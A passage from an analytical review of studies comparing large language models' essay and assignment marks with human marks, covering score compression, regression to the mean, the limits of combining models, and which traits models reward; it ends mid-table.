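A model can match the human average exactly and still misjudge most of the best and worst essays. This happens through score compression, where the model's scores are less spread out than the human scores. Compression caused nearly all of the lost agreement in the worked example with five essays. Rangel and Davalos found it in all 18 open-weight models they tested on ASAP 2.0. The typical model's scores had a standard deviation 0.62 times that of the human scores. On average, the models gave 2.15 to essays that human raters scored 1 and 4.00 to essays that human raters scored 6, though only ten essays in the sample had a human score of 6. The typical model gave a 5 or 6 to only 3% of the 72 essays that human raters scored 5 or 6.

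Both harsh and lenient models compressed their scores. Their signed bias ranged from −0.49 to +0.28 points, and even Kimi-K2.6, which had almost no bias (−0.01), compressed its scores.

A model can also give most essays scores in a narrow range while using nearly the whole scale. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), Google's open-weight model Gemma gave 12,100 TOEFL essays scores from 0.5 to 5.0 on a scale of 0 to 5, but 78.6% of the scores fell between 2.5 and 4.0. The model placed 42.3% of the essays from the lowest of three proficiency bands in a higher band, and 27.0% of those from the highest band in the middle one.

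### Compression at three universities

The most detailed evidence comes from *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, by Giulio Corsi of the University of Cambridge and colleagues. They collected 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham. The Cambridge assignments were exam essays, while the other two universities supplied coursework, including essays, research reports and case studies. University staff had already marked the assignments for the students' degrees on the British scale of 0 to 100, where 70 or more is a First, the 60s an upper second, the 50s a lower second and the 40s a Third.

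In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every assignment without seeing any scored examples. Corsi and colleagues used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and reported agreement on the remaining 608. They also combined the three models' marks in several ways, including a simple average and one weighted toward the more accurate models.

| University | Assignments | Standard deviation of human marks | Best single model (QWK) | Best combination (QWK) | Average error of best combination, in marks |
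|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 9.0 | 0.609 (GPT-5.4) | 0.616 | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 7.0 | 0.409 (Claude) | 0.420 | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 11.2 | 0.334 (Claude) | 0.345 | 8.3 |

Each assignment had only one human mark, so the study cannot measure how well two human markers would have agreed. For comparison, Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of psychology degrees, in which first and second markers' scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. GPT-5.4's rank correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge is within that range, and the best single models at Nottingham (0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.43) fall just below it.

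The average error was the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but QWK was much lower at Nottingham, where the human marks varied less. The errors were larger at Manchester Metropolitan. Even on work that staff had marked in the 60s, the combined marks were off by 5.4 points on average, compared with 2.4 at Cambridge. Differences in the mix of strong and weak work explain only 0.4 points of the 3.1-point gap in average error between these two universities. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or less consistent human marking, but the study cannot separate these.

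All three models' marks were less spread out than the human marks at all three universities. The standard deviation of the models' marks ranged from 0.46 times the human figure (Gemini at Cambridge) to 0.83 times (Claude at Nottingham). Corsi and colleagues also fitted a straight line for each model to predict its mark from the human mark. The slopes were 0.30 for Claude, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.25 for GPT-5.4, so when staff marked one assignment 10 points above another, the models marked it only 2.5 to 3 points higher on average.

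The errors were largest at the two ends of the scale:

| Human mark | Average gap, model minus human |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (First) | −11.9 |

A 12-point gap is wider than a full degree class. The models would have given an upper second to many students who earned a First, and would have passed some who failed.

### How much of the gap is regression to the mean

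Part of this pattern would appear even if the models used the scale exactly as human raters do. Suppose that two human raters mark the same large set of essays. Both give an average mark of 62 with a standard deviation of 10, and their marks correlate at 0.6. Neither compresses the scale relative to the other. If we group the essays by one rater's marks, the other rater's average for each group is as follows:

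| Mark from one rater | Average mark from the other rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | +8 |
| 52 | 56 | +4 |
| 62 | 62 | 0 |
| 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 82 | 74 | −8 |

When we group essays by one rater's marks, the other rater seems to over-mark the weak essays and under-mark the strong ones. If we group them by the other rater's marks instead, the same pattern appears with the roles reversed. This is regression to the mean. A very high mark usually reflects both a good essay and a reader who happened to like it more than most would. Another reader will tend to see the same quality but may not like it as much.

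For raters *A* and *B* with correlation *r* and standard deviations *s*, the expected mark from *B* is

$$E[B \mid A] = \bar B + r\,\frac{s_B}{s_A}\,(A-\bar A)$$

The slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations. In the example it is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A slope below 1 can therefore come from imperfect agreement, compression or both.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new instrument with a standard one. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, showed that when the two measurements are equally spread, the difference between them (new minus standard) always correlates negatively with the standard, at −√((1 − *r*)/2), where *r* is the correlation between the two measurements. For *r* = 0.6 this is −0.45. In their data, the difference between finger and arm blood pressure fell as arm pressure rose (a correlation of −0.14)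 but grew as finger pressure rose (+0.44). A researcher could have reported either trend, depending on which measurement they put on the horizontal axis.

The ratio of standard deviations is better evidence of compression because it does not depend on the correlation. It is 1 for the two raters in the example, and would still be 1 if they correlated at 0.3. The ratios of 0.46 to 0.83 at the three universities therefore suggest more than ordinary disagreement. The trend in the errors was also steeper than regression to the mean would produce. Corsi and colleagues found correlations of −0.79 to −0.83 between a model's error and the human mark. If a rater's marks were as spread out as the staff's and correlated with them about as well as the models' did, near 0.47, that correlation would be about −0.51.

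The same figures give a rough estimate of how much each cause contributes. An assignment that staff marked 75 is about 11.6 points above the human average of 63.4. The weighted average of the three models' marks has a mean of 60.9 and a slope of 0.27, so the expected model mark for this assignment is 64, which is 11 points too low. Imperfect correlation accounts for about 6 of these points, since a rater whose marks were as spread out as the staff's, but correlated with them at only 0.47, would also fall short by that much. The models' lower average accounts for about 2.5 points and their narrower spread for just over 2. More than half of the under-marking at this level would therefore remain if the models' marks were not compressed.

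The ratio of standard deviations can also mislead because, as Bland and Altman point out, measurements with more error spread more. A single human mark includes the rater's own peculiarities, which widen the spread of human marks. If the reliability of one mark is 0.60, the judgment that raters share has a standard deviation only √0.60, or about 0.77, times that of the marks. A model that gave every essay exactly the mark that many raters would agree on would then have a ratio of 0.77 and look compressed.

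Claude's ratio of 0.83 at Nottingham is therefore weak evidence of compression. Gemini's 0.46 at Cambridge is much stronger evidence, because noise in the human marks could explain it only if their reliability were about 0.21, far below the published range for compulsory units. The ASAP 2.0 result is also evidence of compression, because the human raters' agreement of 0.745 would explain a ratio of about 0.86, but the typical model's was 0.62.

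### Why combining models did not help

Averaging several human raters removes part of their individual error, but averaging several models made almost no difference at the three universities. The weighted average changed QWK by −0.002, +0.010 and +0.011 compared with the best single model, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Averaging still has some practical use, because the best single model differed between universities and a school would not know in advance which to choose.

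Averaging several models' marks cannot undo compression that all the models share. If three models give a First-class essay 63, 64 and 65, the average is 64, which is still too low. Averaging can reduce the remaining errors only to the extent that they differ between models. The models' errors correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, partly because every error is measured against the same human mark. After controlling for the human mark, the correlation was still 0.74 to 0.78. The standard deviation of the average of three equally large errors with correlation *c* is √((1 + 2*c*)/3) times that of a single error. Averaging would reduce the standard deviation by 42% if the errors were independent, but by only 8% if they correlated at 0.76.

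All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Their agreement could easily make their marks seem more reliable than they are. An earlier report from the same project, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, found that at least two of the three models chose the same degree class for over 99% of assignments, so a majority vote would nearly always produce a clear result. However, the models' classes matched the human class only 35% to 65% of the time.

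These correlated errors could come from mistakes in the human marks rather than mistakes the models share. If a member of staff marked a good assignment too low, three accurate models would all appear to over-mark it by the same amount. With only one human mark per assignment, shared model error cannot be distinguished from human error. A second independent human mark on even some of the assignments would have helped to tell them apart.

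Rangel and Davalos found that taking the median of several models' scores did not improve agreement with human raters on school essays. The median of the three open-weight models that agreed best with them had a QWK of 0.594, slightly below the 0.604 of the best model alone, and the median of 17 models reached only 0.535. *MADRAG* (2026) tested a system in which models debate an essay's trait scores. The test essays came from ASAP sets 7 and 8, and each had received the lowest or highest score from at least one human rater. Debate alone improved agreement somewhat but did not correct the models' tendency to give middling scores.

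### Why stretching the marks raised the average error

If a model's marks are too close together, a school could spread them out with simple arithmetic. Corsi and colleagues worked out two corrections using the one-fifth of assignments they had set aside, then applied them to the rest. The first added a constant to each model's marks. The second also stretched the marks away from their average until they had the same mean and spread as the human marks. For the weighted average of the three models, the second correction multiplied each mark's distance from the mean by 2.11 at Cambridge, 1.91 at Manchester Metropolitan and 1.42 at Nottingham.

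| Correction to Claude's marks | QWK | Average error, in marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 7.39 |
| Add 3.9 points | 0.459 | 6.71 |
| Match the human mean and spread | 0.491 | 7.58 |

Adding a constant improved both measures. Stretching raised QWK further but made the average error worse than before any correction, because it enlarges a model's mistakes as well as its correct distinctions. If a model wrongly places an average essay 4 points above the mean, doubling the spread places it 8 points above.

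The formula for the spread of the gap between two sets of marks shows the trade-off. If the averages match and the model's standard deviation is *k* times the human one, then

$$s_{m-h} = s_h\sqrt{1 + k^2 - 2rk}$$

This is smallest when *k* equals the correlation *r*. A rater who agrees only partly with the human marks therefore makes smaller errors, by this measure, by staying close to the average. With a correlation of 0.47 and a human standard deviation of 10, the figures are:

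| Model spread as a share of human spread | Standard deviation of the gap, in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 8.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 8.9 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 10.3 | 0.47 |

QWK rises with the spread because the squared gaps expected by chance grow faster than the actual squared gaps. Both measures are valid, but they suit different purposes. Stretching the marks would lead a university to award about the right number of Firsts, but many would go to the wrong students because the order of the assignments stays the same. Only a model that ranks the work more accurately can improve both measures much further.

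### Two smaller studies of university essays

Lundgren (2024) had already found compression, a narrower spread of grades than teachers give, in university marking. In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, GPT-4 graded 60 master's essays in political science from the University of Gothenburg, of about 3,500 words each. The teachers' grades, on a 1–7 scale, averaged 4.95 with a standard deviation of 1.47. GPT-4's average ranged from 5.03 to 5.60 depending on the prompt, but its standard deviation was only 0.45 to 0.81. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave the same grade as the teacher on 35% of essays, and unweighted kappa, which counts only exact matches as agreement, was 0.18.

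The longest prompt specified an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and included an instruction not to be afraid of low or high grades. The standard deviation of GPT-4's grades still reached only 0.81. GPT-4 graded each essay separately, so it could not check whether its grades as a whole had the requested spread.

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. Each model marked the essays under four conditions, some of which included examples of human marks. The models' average overall marks ranged from 3.6 points below the human average of 66.1 to 7.3 points above it. In every condition, their overall marks were less spread out than the human marks. On individual criteria, the models' marks varied 28% to 76% as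 much as the human marks.

The models' marks also barely followed the human ones. For each 1-point rise in the human mark, the model's mark rose by only 0.038 points on average. Models gave an essay with a human mark of 50 about 16 points more on average, and one with a human mark of 80 about 13 points fewer. The narrower spread of the models' marks cannot explain so small a slope. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the models' spread to the human raters' spread. That ratio was 0.28 to 0.76, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.14. The main problem in this study seems to be that the models and the human raters disagreed about which essays were better.

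The design of Kay and colleagues' study also exaggerates the pattern. They used human marks to choose the 50 essays from a pool of 450, so that the sample would include more weak and strong work, but only one academic had marked each essay. Choosing essays this way favors those that the academic happened to mark unusually high or low. It also lowers the ratio of spreads. If essays are selected so that one rater's standard deviation in the earlier example rises from 10 to 15, the other rater's rises only to about 12. The ratio is then 0.80, although neither rater compresses the scale. The three-university study and the ASAP 2.0 test avoid this problem because neither selected essays by mark.

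In the bioscience essays, Kay and colleagues found that the amount of compression varied between models and conditions, but they found no sign that it varied between the seven criteria. This is relevant to the claim that models fail mainly on certain qualities. The models' average marks did differ by criterion, from 16.1 points above the human average on content to 8 points below it on presentation.

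### Possible causes

None of these studies shows why models compress scores, but they make some explanations less likely. Random variation is not the cause, because when Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, each model's marks for the same assignment typically varied by less than a point. Compression also appeared in every model family and size that Rangel and Davalos tested, so they consider it unlikely to come from one company's training method.

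A model might give marks near the middle when it is uncertain, because a middle mark keeps the expected error small. If so, the models do not adjust the spread of their marks to their actual accuracy. Claude spread its marks most widely at Nottingham, where its rank correlation with staff was 0.46, and Gemini spread its marks least at Cambridge, where its correlation was higher, at 0.58.

Rubrics may contribute too. Kay and colleagues suggest that models struggle with levels that differ by a single word, such as "excellent" and "outstanding", which experienced raters learn to interpret through practice. Rangel and Davalos also suspect that rubrics offer too little guidance at the extremes. Neither team tested its explanation by rewriting a rubric.

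The bioscience study offers some evidence against another possible explanation, that a model cannot judge what counts as exceptional when it sees only one essay at a time. Compression was strongest when the models marked all the essays in a single conversation, with the rubric but no human marks. Seeing other essays evidently does not help much unless the model is also given their human marks, and even that helped only a little in this study.

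### What compression could mean for original essays

The three-university study did not measure originality separately, so it offers only indirect evidence of how models mark original work. Some of its prompts included a summary of Cambridge's criteria, which describes a First as showing "original critical analysis". The description of an upper second mentions good knowledge, organization and clear argument, but not originality. If human raters follow such criteria, unusually original essays will be more common among the Firsts. Models would then mark them about 12 points too low on average, as they do other Firsts, even if they detected the originality and ranked those essays highest.

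This depends on where human raters place original essays. A rater who dislikes an unconventional approach may give the essay a mark in the low 60s, where the models' average error was small. Regression to the mean will also be stronger if raters disagree about originality. An essay that earned 80 because one rater admired its originality would probably get a lower mark from another human rater too.

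Lundgren suggests that original work could also lose marks if a model responds mainly to language, since an essay might use its evidence very creatively but have below-average prose. Lundgren had no creativity scores to test this possibility. Deborah Talmi, a joint senior author of the three-university study, said in a University of Cambridge announcement that relying on models for grading "underestimates brilliance". The study's results support this if brilliance means a First-class mark, but they do not show that original Firsts lose more marks than conventional ones.

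To find out whether models have trouble judging originality itself, researchers would need to compare original and conventional essays that had received the same human mark, preferably an average from several raters. If models under-marked both kinds equally, compression and regression to the mean would be enough to explain the low marks. If they under-marked the original essays more, that would suggest trouble with originality.

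## What models and human raters reward in the same essay

Two raters can give an essay the same total for different reasons. Suppose each rater scores ideas and language out of 5 and adds the two. One gives 5 for ideas and 2 for language, while the other gives 3 for ideas and 4 for language. Both totals are 7 out of 10, so any measure of agreement on the total counts this essay as a perfect match, even though the first rater would tell the student to work on grammar and the second would ask for better ideas.

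### Why totals can agree better than their parts

In this example, a two-point gap on ideas and a two-point gap on language run in opposite directions and cancel exactly. Partial cancellation is enough to make totals agree better than trait scores. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the gaps between model and human scores on two traits, the variance of the gap in the total is

$$\operatorname{Var}(d_1+d_2) = \operatorname{Var}(d_1) + \operatorname{Var}(d_2) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(d_1,d_2)$$

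Suppose human scores on each trait have a standard deviation of 1, and scores on any two traits correlate at 0.7 because good writers tend to do well on both. The model's score on each trait is the human score plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. Model and human scores on a single trait then correlate at 1/√2, or 0.71. If the errors on two traits are independent, the human totals have a variance of 3.4 and the errors in the model's totals have a variance of 2, so the model and human totals correlate at √(3.4/5.4), or 0.79. With nine such traits, the correlation would be 0.93, although the model would be no better at judging any one of them.

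How much better the totals agree than the individual traits depends on how the errors in the trait scores are related. If the model tends to score language too low when it scores ideas too high, so that the errors correlate at −0.5, the correlation between two-trait totals rises to 0.88. If a halo effect makes the errors correlate at 0.7, the totals agree no better than the traits.

In *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?*, Bannò, Vydana and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score learners' essays on nine aspects of language ability, such as vocabulary range, grammatical accuracy and coherence. For each aspect, GPT-4 chose the best description from a European proficiency scale. The average of the nine scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human holistic score. However, the collection has no human scores for the separate aspects, and Bannò and colleagues caution that a strong correlation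 for the average does not mean each score measured its intended aspect.

Human raters also tend to agree with each other more on holistic scores than on trait scores. According to the earlier research that Bannò and colleagues review, scoring traits separately takes more effort, and raters sometimes confuse one criterion with another. This limits how closely a model can match human trait scores, so a model that agrees less with human raters on traits than on overall quality may not be worse at judging traits.

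### Overall and trait scores in three collections

Kucia and colleagues found a large difference between overall and trait scoring. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a QWK of 0.60 on the overall scores of ASAP 2.0. On trait scores, its average QWK was 0.41 for DREsS and 0.32 for ELLIPSE, the two collections of learner writing.

These figures come from different essays, so the scoring format may not be what lowered agreement. The ASAP 2.0 essays are by students in US schools, many of them native speakers, and are scored from 1 to 6, while the learner essays are scored from 1 to 5. Human scores also vary less on ELLIPSE, with standard deviations of 0.58 to 0.69 against 1.01 on ASAP 2.0, which lowers QWK even when errors are the same size. The prompts also differed, as the 0.60 comes from a prompt with the full rubric and the other two figures from one that only named the traits and the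 scale. With a similarly short prompt, the ASAP 2.0 figure was 0.53.

The results for individual traits are also evidence against a simple effect of format. The last column of the table gives estimates, based on the formula from the first section, of what QWK would be if the model's average matched the human average and nothing else changed. These estimates are approximate because Kucia and colleagues averaged their results over two parts of each collection.

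| Collection | Score | QWK | Signed bias | Estimated QWK without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Overall | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE | Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE | Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 | 0.43 |
| ELLIPSE | Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.45 |
| ELLIPSE | Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.49 |
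| DREsS | Language | 0.46 | −0.50 | 0.56 |
| DREsS | Organization | 0.39 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
| DREsS | Content | 0.39 | +0.18 | 0.40 |

The model scored six traits, including cohesion, where its QWK was almost the same as for the overall scores on ASAP 2.0. Agreement was lowest on grammar and conventions, where the model scored about one point below the human raters on a scale whose top and bottom scores are only four points apart. It matched the human grammar score exactly on just 7% of essays.

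Most of the disagreement on grammar and conventions comes from this harshness. Without it, the estimated QWK for grammar rises from 0.20 to 0.49, and the average for ELLIPSE rises from 0.32 to 0.50, which closes nearly two-thirds of the gap with ASAP 2.0. The model therefore ranked the essays on grammar almost as well as on cohesion, but scored nearly all of them too low.

On DREsS, the model scored language most harshly, but its language scores also agreed best with those of human raters. Its average score for content was close to the human average, but it disagreed more with the raters about which essays had better content. Kucia and colleagues describe this as inconsistent scoring rather than harshness. Because each essay had only one human reference score, they could not tell how much of the inconsistency came from the model and how much from ordinary disagreement between human raters.

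The harshness on grammar and conventions was so consistent that five essays were enough to distinguish it from zero. The small bias on DREsS content took 95 to 340 essays to detect, and in one case was not detected in the whole sample of 6,508. Adding the full rubric barely changed the bias on grammar (−0.95) and made the model harsher on cohesion (−0.55).

Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters adjust their expectations to the writer and forgive errors as long as the message is clear. The prompts did not include the writers' age, level or first language, so the model may have compared learners with an idealized native speaker. The researchers did not test this by adding the missing information.

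*Assessing Reliability and Divergence of Human vs. AI Writing Evaluation*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, reports a similar contrast in 82 expository compositions by Chinese learners of English. ChatGPT scored content and organization higher than human raters did, but scored language lower. In the bioscience essays described earlier, the models' marks were also well above the human average for content and below it for presentation. When such scores are combined into a total, higher marks for content can offset lower marks for language and hide the disagreement.

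### Twenty German stories and 37 teachers

Comparing overall and trait scores on the same texts avoids the problem of comparing different collections of texts. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2025) did this with 20 stories that German pupils in years 7 and 8 had written for school assessments, based on Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" or on paintings by Edward Hopper. Thirty-seven teachers rated the stories on ten criteria, including overall quality, using a six-point scale. Three to seven teachers rated each story, and the study used their average rating.

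Five models rated every story ten times on the same criteria. Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were so inconsistent between runs that their trait scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI's o1-preview agreed most closely with the teachers. The last two columns of the table give the correlation between each criterion and the overall rating, for the teachers and for the model.

| Criterion | Teachers' average | o1-preview's average | Rank correlation, model and teachers | Link with overall rating, teachers | Link with overall rating, o1-preview |
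|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 3.61 | 4.96 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Introduction | 3.85 | 4.87 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Main part | 3.77 | 4.78 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Conclusion | 3.76 | 4.54 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Plot logic | 3.93 | 5.19 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Imagery and description | 3.99 | 4.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Speech and inner monologue | 3.71 | 4.42 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
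| Expression and sentence structure | 3.74 | 4.11 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3.43 | 2.91 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Overall | 3.65 | 4.41 | 0.74 | – | – |

The model agreed with the teachers more closely on the overall rating than on seven of the nine criteria. Its ratings had an average correlation with theirs of 0.76 for the four language criteria and 0.52 for the five content criteria. GPT-4o showed a similar difference, with averages of 0.67 and 0.38. Some of the difference between language and content could come from the stories themselves, because the teachers' average ratings varied more on spelling (a standard deviation of 1.16) than on the introduction (0.79), and a narrower spread lowers correlations.

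Spelling was the only criterion that o1-preview scored lower than the teachers did, although the difference was not statistically significant. The model and the teachers largely agreed on which stories had better spelling, but spelling was more closely linked to the model's overall rating (0.89) than to the teachers' (0.61). They agreed just as well on which stories used speech and inner monologue effectively, but this made much less difference to the model's overall rating than to the teachers'.

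The correlations with the overall rating do not prove that poor spelling led the model to give lower overall ratings, because pupils who spell well may also write better stories in other ways. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on 20 stories. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.23 to 0.83 for the teachers' correlation of 0.61 and 0.74 to 0.96 for the model's 0.89.

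GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated similarly with spelling (0.89), but they correlated at 0.75 or more with every criterion, and GPT-3.5's at 0.86 or more. Seßler and colleagues suggest this is because a model writes its ratings one after another, so each partly depends on those before it. Such a halo effect makes it hard to tell which criteria mattered most.

### Short essays, long essays and small errors

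Mathew and colleagues read essays whose model and human scores were far apart. Many of the essays with very low human scores were readable but short, with little support for their claims. Models often scored these slightly higher than human raters did, with comments that the essay addressed the question even if its argument was weak. Essays with the highest human score often contained small mistakes in spelling, punctuation or capitalization. Models tended to mention these mistakes and give the essays lower scores.

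An automatic checker found at least one apparent error, most often in spelling, in every essay with the highest human score. Human raters therefore do not require flawless writing for a top score, but this does not show that the errors caused the models' lower scores. Low-scoring essays are usually short and high-scoring ones long, so models that merely compress scores toward the middle of the scale would seem generous to short essays and severe on long ones. Mathew and colleagues state that current datasets cannot test whether human raters are more tolerant of small errors in well-developed essays.

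Rangel and Davalos found the same pattern with newer models. On ASAP 2.0, the typical open-weight model scored the shortest fifth of essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points above the human score and the longest fifth (478 words or more) 0.78 points below it. On 36 of the 1,000 essays, at least two-thirds of the models differed from the human score by two points or more. The models scored 24 of these essays below the human score, with a median length of 674 words, and 12 above it, with a median length of 236.

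Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, while the median for the models was 0.42. Imperfect agreement between the models and human raters could alone account for much of this difference. The typical model's scores correlated at 0.53 with the human scores. If they were related to length only through this agreement, they would correlate with it at 0.53 × 0.73, or about 0.39, which is close to the observed 0.42. But random error in the human scores weakens both of the correlations used here. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.745, the expected figure is 0.39 / 0.745, or about 0.52. The models would then seem to give length somewhat less weight than human raters do, but the difference would be much smaller than it appears from comparing 0.42 with 0.73.

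Length does not have the same role in every collection. Kucia and colleagues compared its correlation with human scores and with those of Llama 3.1 70B:

| Collection | Human scores and length | Model scores and length |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ELLIPSE, the model's scores rose more with length than the human scores did, so we can't conclude that models generally ignore length, or that they generally reward it more than human raters do.

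Researchers disagree about why essay length and human scores are strongly linked on ASAP 2.0. Kucia and colleagues attribute the link to a human tendency to confuse length with quality, while Mathew and colleagues suggest that human raters value development, which takes more words. Neither team measured development separately from length. A model whose scores follow length less closely may score more accurately if human raters are rewarding length itself, but if they are rewarding extra reasons and evidence, the model is missing something the rubric asks for.

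### Measurable features of university work

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi and colleagues compared marks with 33 measurable features of each assignment, including word count, variety of vocabulary, sentence length, readability, connecting words and errors. They used the same 608 psychology assignments as in the results on compression.

Staff marks correlated reliably with five features: the share of uncommon words, two readability measures, and the numbers of grammar and spelling errors. The weighted average of the three models' marks correlated reliably with 20 features, all in the same direction as the correlations for staff marks.

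Counting reliable correlations exaggerates the difference, because averaging three models' marks removes some of the random variation that could hide a weak correlation. Corsi and colleagues therefore also tested each model separately. They condensed the 33 features into six broader components. These components and the university together explained 11.1% of the variance in human marks, 38.5% in the combined model marks, and 32.0% to 36.5% in the marks from single models.

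Noise in the human marks probably explains part of this gap, since each assignment had only one mark. Noise could explain the whole gap only if the reliability of a human mark were about 0.35 (11.1 / 32.0). The rest could come from qualities that human markers value but simple text measures don't capture, such as an accurate grasp of the subject.

For individual components, "more predictable" does not always mean "more strongly rewarded". The table gives the average change in marks for a one-unit increase in each of three components, with the others held constant.

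| Component | Human marks | Combined model marks |
|---|---|---|
| Length and density of information | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Richness of vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 | 0.34 |

Longer and more informative work earned about as many extra marks from the models as from staff. Length and informativeness explained more of the variation in the models' marks, mainly because those marks varied less for other reasons.

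Corsi and colleagues emphasize sentence complexity, which predicted every model's marks but not the human ones. The human estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.34, so a human preference as large as the models' is barely compatible with the data, but a smaller one is quite possible. The general pattern also varied between universities. The models' marks correlated more strongly than the human marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham.

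This analysis is correlational, as Corsi and colleagues acknowledge. A model might give higher marks to essays with complex sentences because of the sentences themselves, or because students who write that way also tend to make arguments that the model scores highly.

*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, also presented at the 2026 AERA meeting, compares how 16 features of 505 English essays by Chinese high school students relate to scores from human raters and from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Overall scores from Qwen and the human raters were highly consistent, but Qwen put more weight on accurate grammar, advanced vocabulary and complex sentences, especially in high-scoring essays. Human raters tolerated minor errors and gave more weight to content and visual presentation.

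In the model's scores, complex vocabulary also made up for grammar and spelling mistakes. A learner who tries ambitious words and gets some of them wrong may score higher than the model's attention to errors would suggest. These results are correlational too, and the conference abstract gives the direction of each preference but not its size. They still show that a model and human raters can agree closely on overall scores while rewarding different qualities, like the two raters in the example who both gave 7 out of 10.

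### Scoring language harshly and giving it more weight

Models give language a lot of weight but also score it low. Both findings can be true because harshness and weight are separate. Harshness is how low a rater's scores for a trait are on average, while weight is how much the overall score changes when the trait score changes.

Suppose human raters base 70% of the overall score on content and 30% on language, while a model bases 40% on content and 60% on language. The table shows their scores for two essays, first when both give the same trait scores and then when the model scores language one point lower.

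| Essay | Content | Language | Human overall score | Model overall score | Model overall score, language one point lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The different weights reverse the order of the essays. The model's lower language scores reduce both of its overall scores by 0.6 points but do not change the order. A school could correct the harshness, but not the weights, by adding a constant to the model's scores.

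Kucia and colleagues compared scores on each trait, so their results mainly show how harshly models score and do not show how a model combines traits into an overall score. The German stories, the psychology assignments and the 505 Chinese students' essays provide evidence about how much weight models give each trait. Generous scores for content could also help explain why the models Mathew and colleagues tested were lenient toward short essays that answered the question without developing an argument.

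Not every model seems to give language the most weight. Mathew and colleagues counted how often each model's comments praised or criticized each trait in the grade 7 narratives of ASAP set 7. They then trained a separate statistical model to predict the scores from these counts and measured each count's contribution to the predictions. Criticism of conventions contributed most for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4.1, praise for ideas contributed more than twice as much as anything else. For GPT-5 mini, criticism of style and praise for ideas contributed almost equally. The method assumes that a model's comments reflect what influenced its score, so it too shows only an association. Still, GPT-4.1's results are evidence against a general claim that models judge writing mostly by its surface features.

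None of these studies changed one quality of an essay while keeping the others the same. Researchers could correct the spelling and grammar in copies of the essays, leave the ideas and their order alone, and have models and human raters score both versions unlabeled. The average change in overall score would show how much correct spelling and grammar affect the scores from models and from human raters. Comparisons of existing essays cannot isolate this effect cleanly, because students who make fewer errors often write longer and better-argued essays too.

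## Scores for originality and creativity in student writing

Researchers cannot change an essay's originality as neatly as they can correct its spelling, so to find out whether models misjudge originality, they have to compare model and human scores for originality itself. Few have done so with student essays. If models fail most on creativity, their scores should agree with human scores less on creativity than on other qualities of the same essays.

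### Five models and 67 Italian essays

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model scores for 67 essays in Italian from a master's course in psychology. Each essay was about 2,500 to 3,000 words long and proposed an original project to promote mental well-being. Two human raters who knew the course scored each essay for coherence (out of 10), originality (8), pertinence to the theme of well-being (6) and feasibility (6), for a total out of 30. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 3.1 and DeepSeek Prover v2 then each scored every essay three times on the same criteria.

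The models' totals were almost unrelated to the human totals. QWK ranged from −0.04 for Mistral to 0.02 for DeepSeek, and rank correlations from −0.03 to 0.09. Giving all 67 essays the human average of 26.3 would have been more accurate. The root mean square error (the square root of the average squared gap) would have been about 2.2 points, compared with 2.4 to 3.6 points for the models.

The next table shows signed bias (model minus human) for each criterion.

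| Criterion (maximum) | Human average | Claude 3.5 | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
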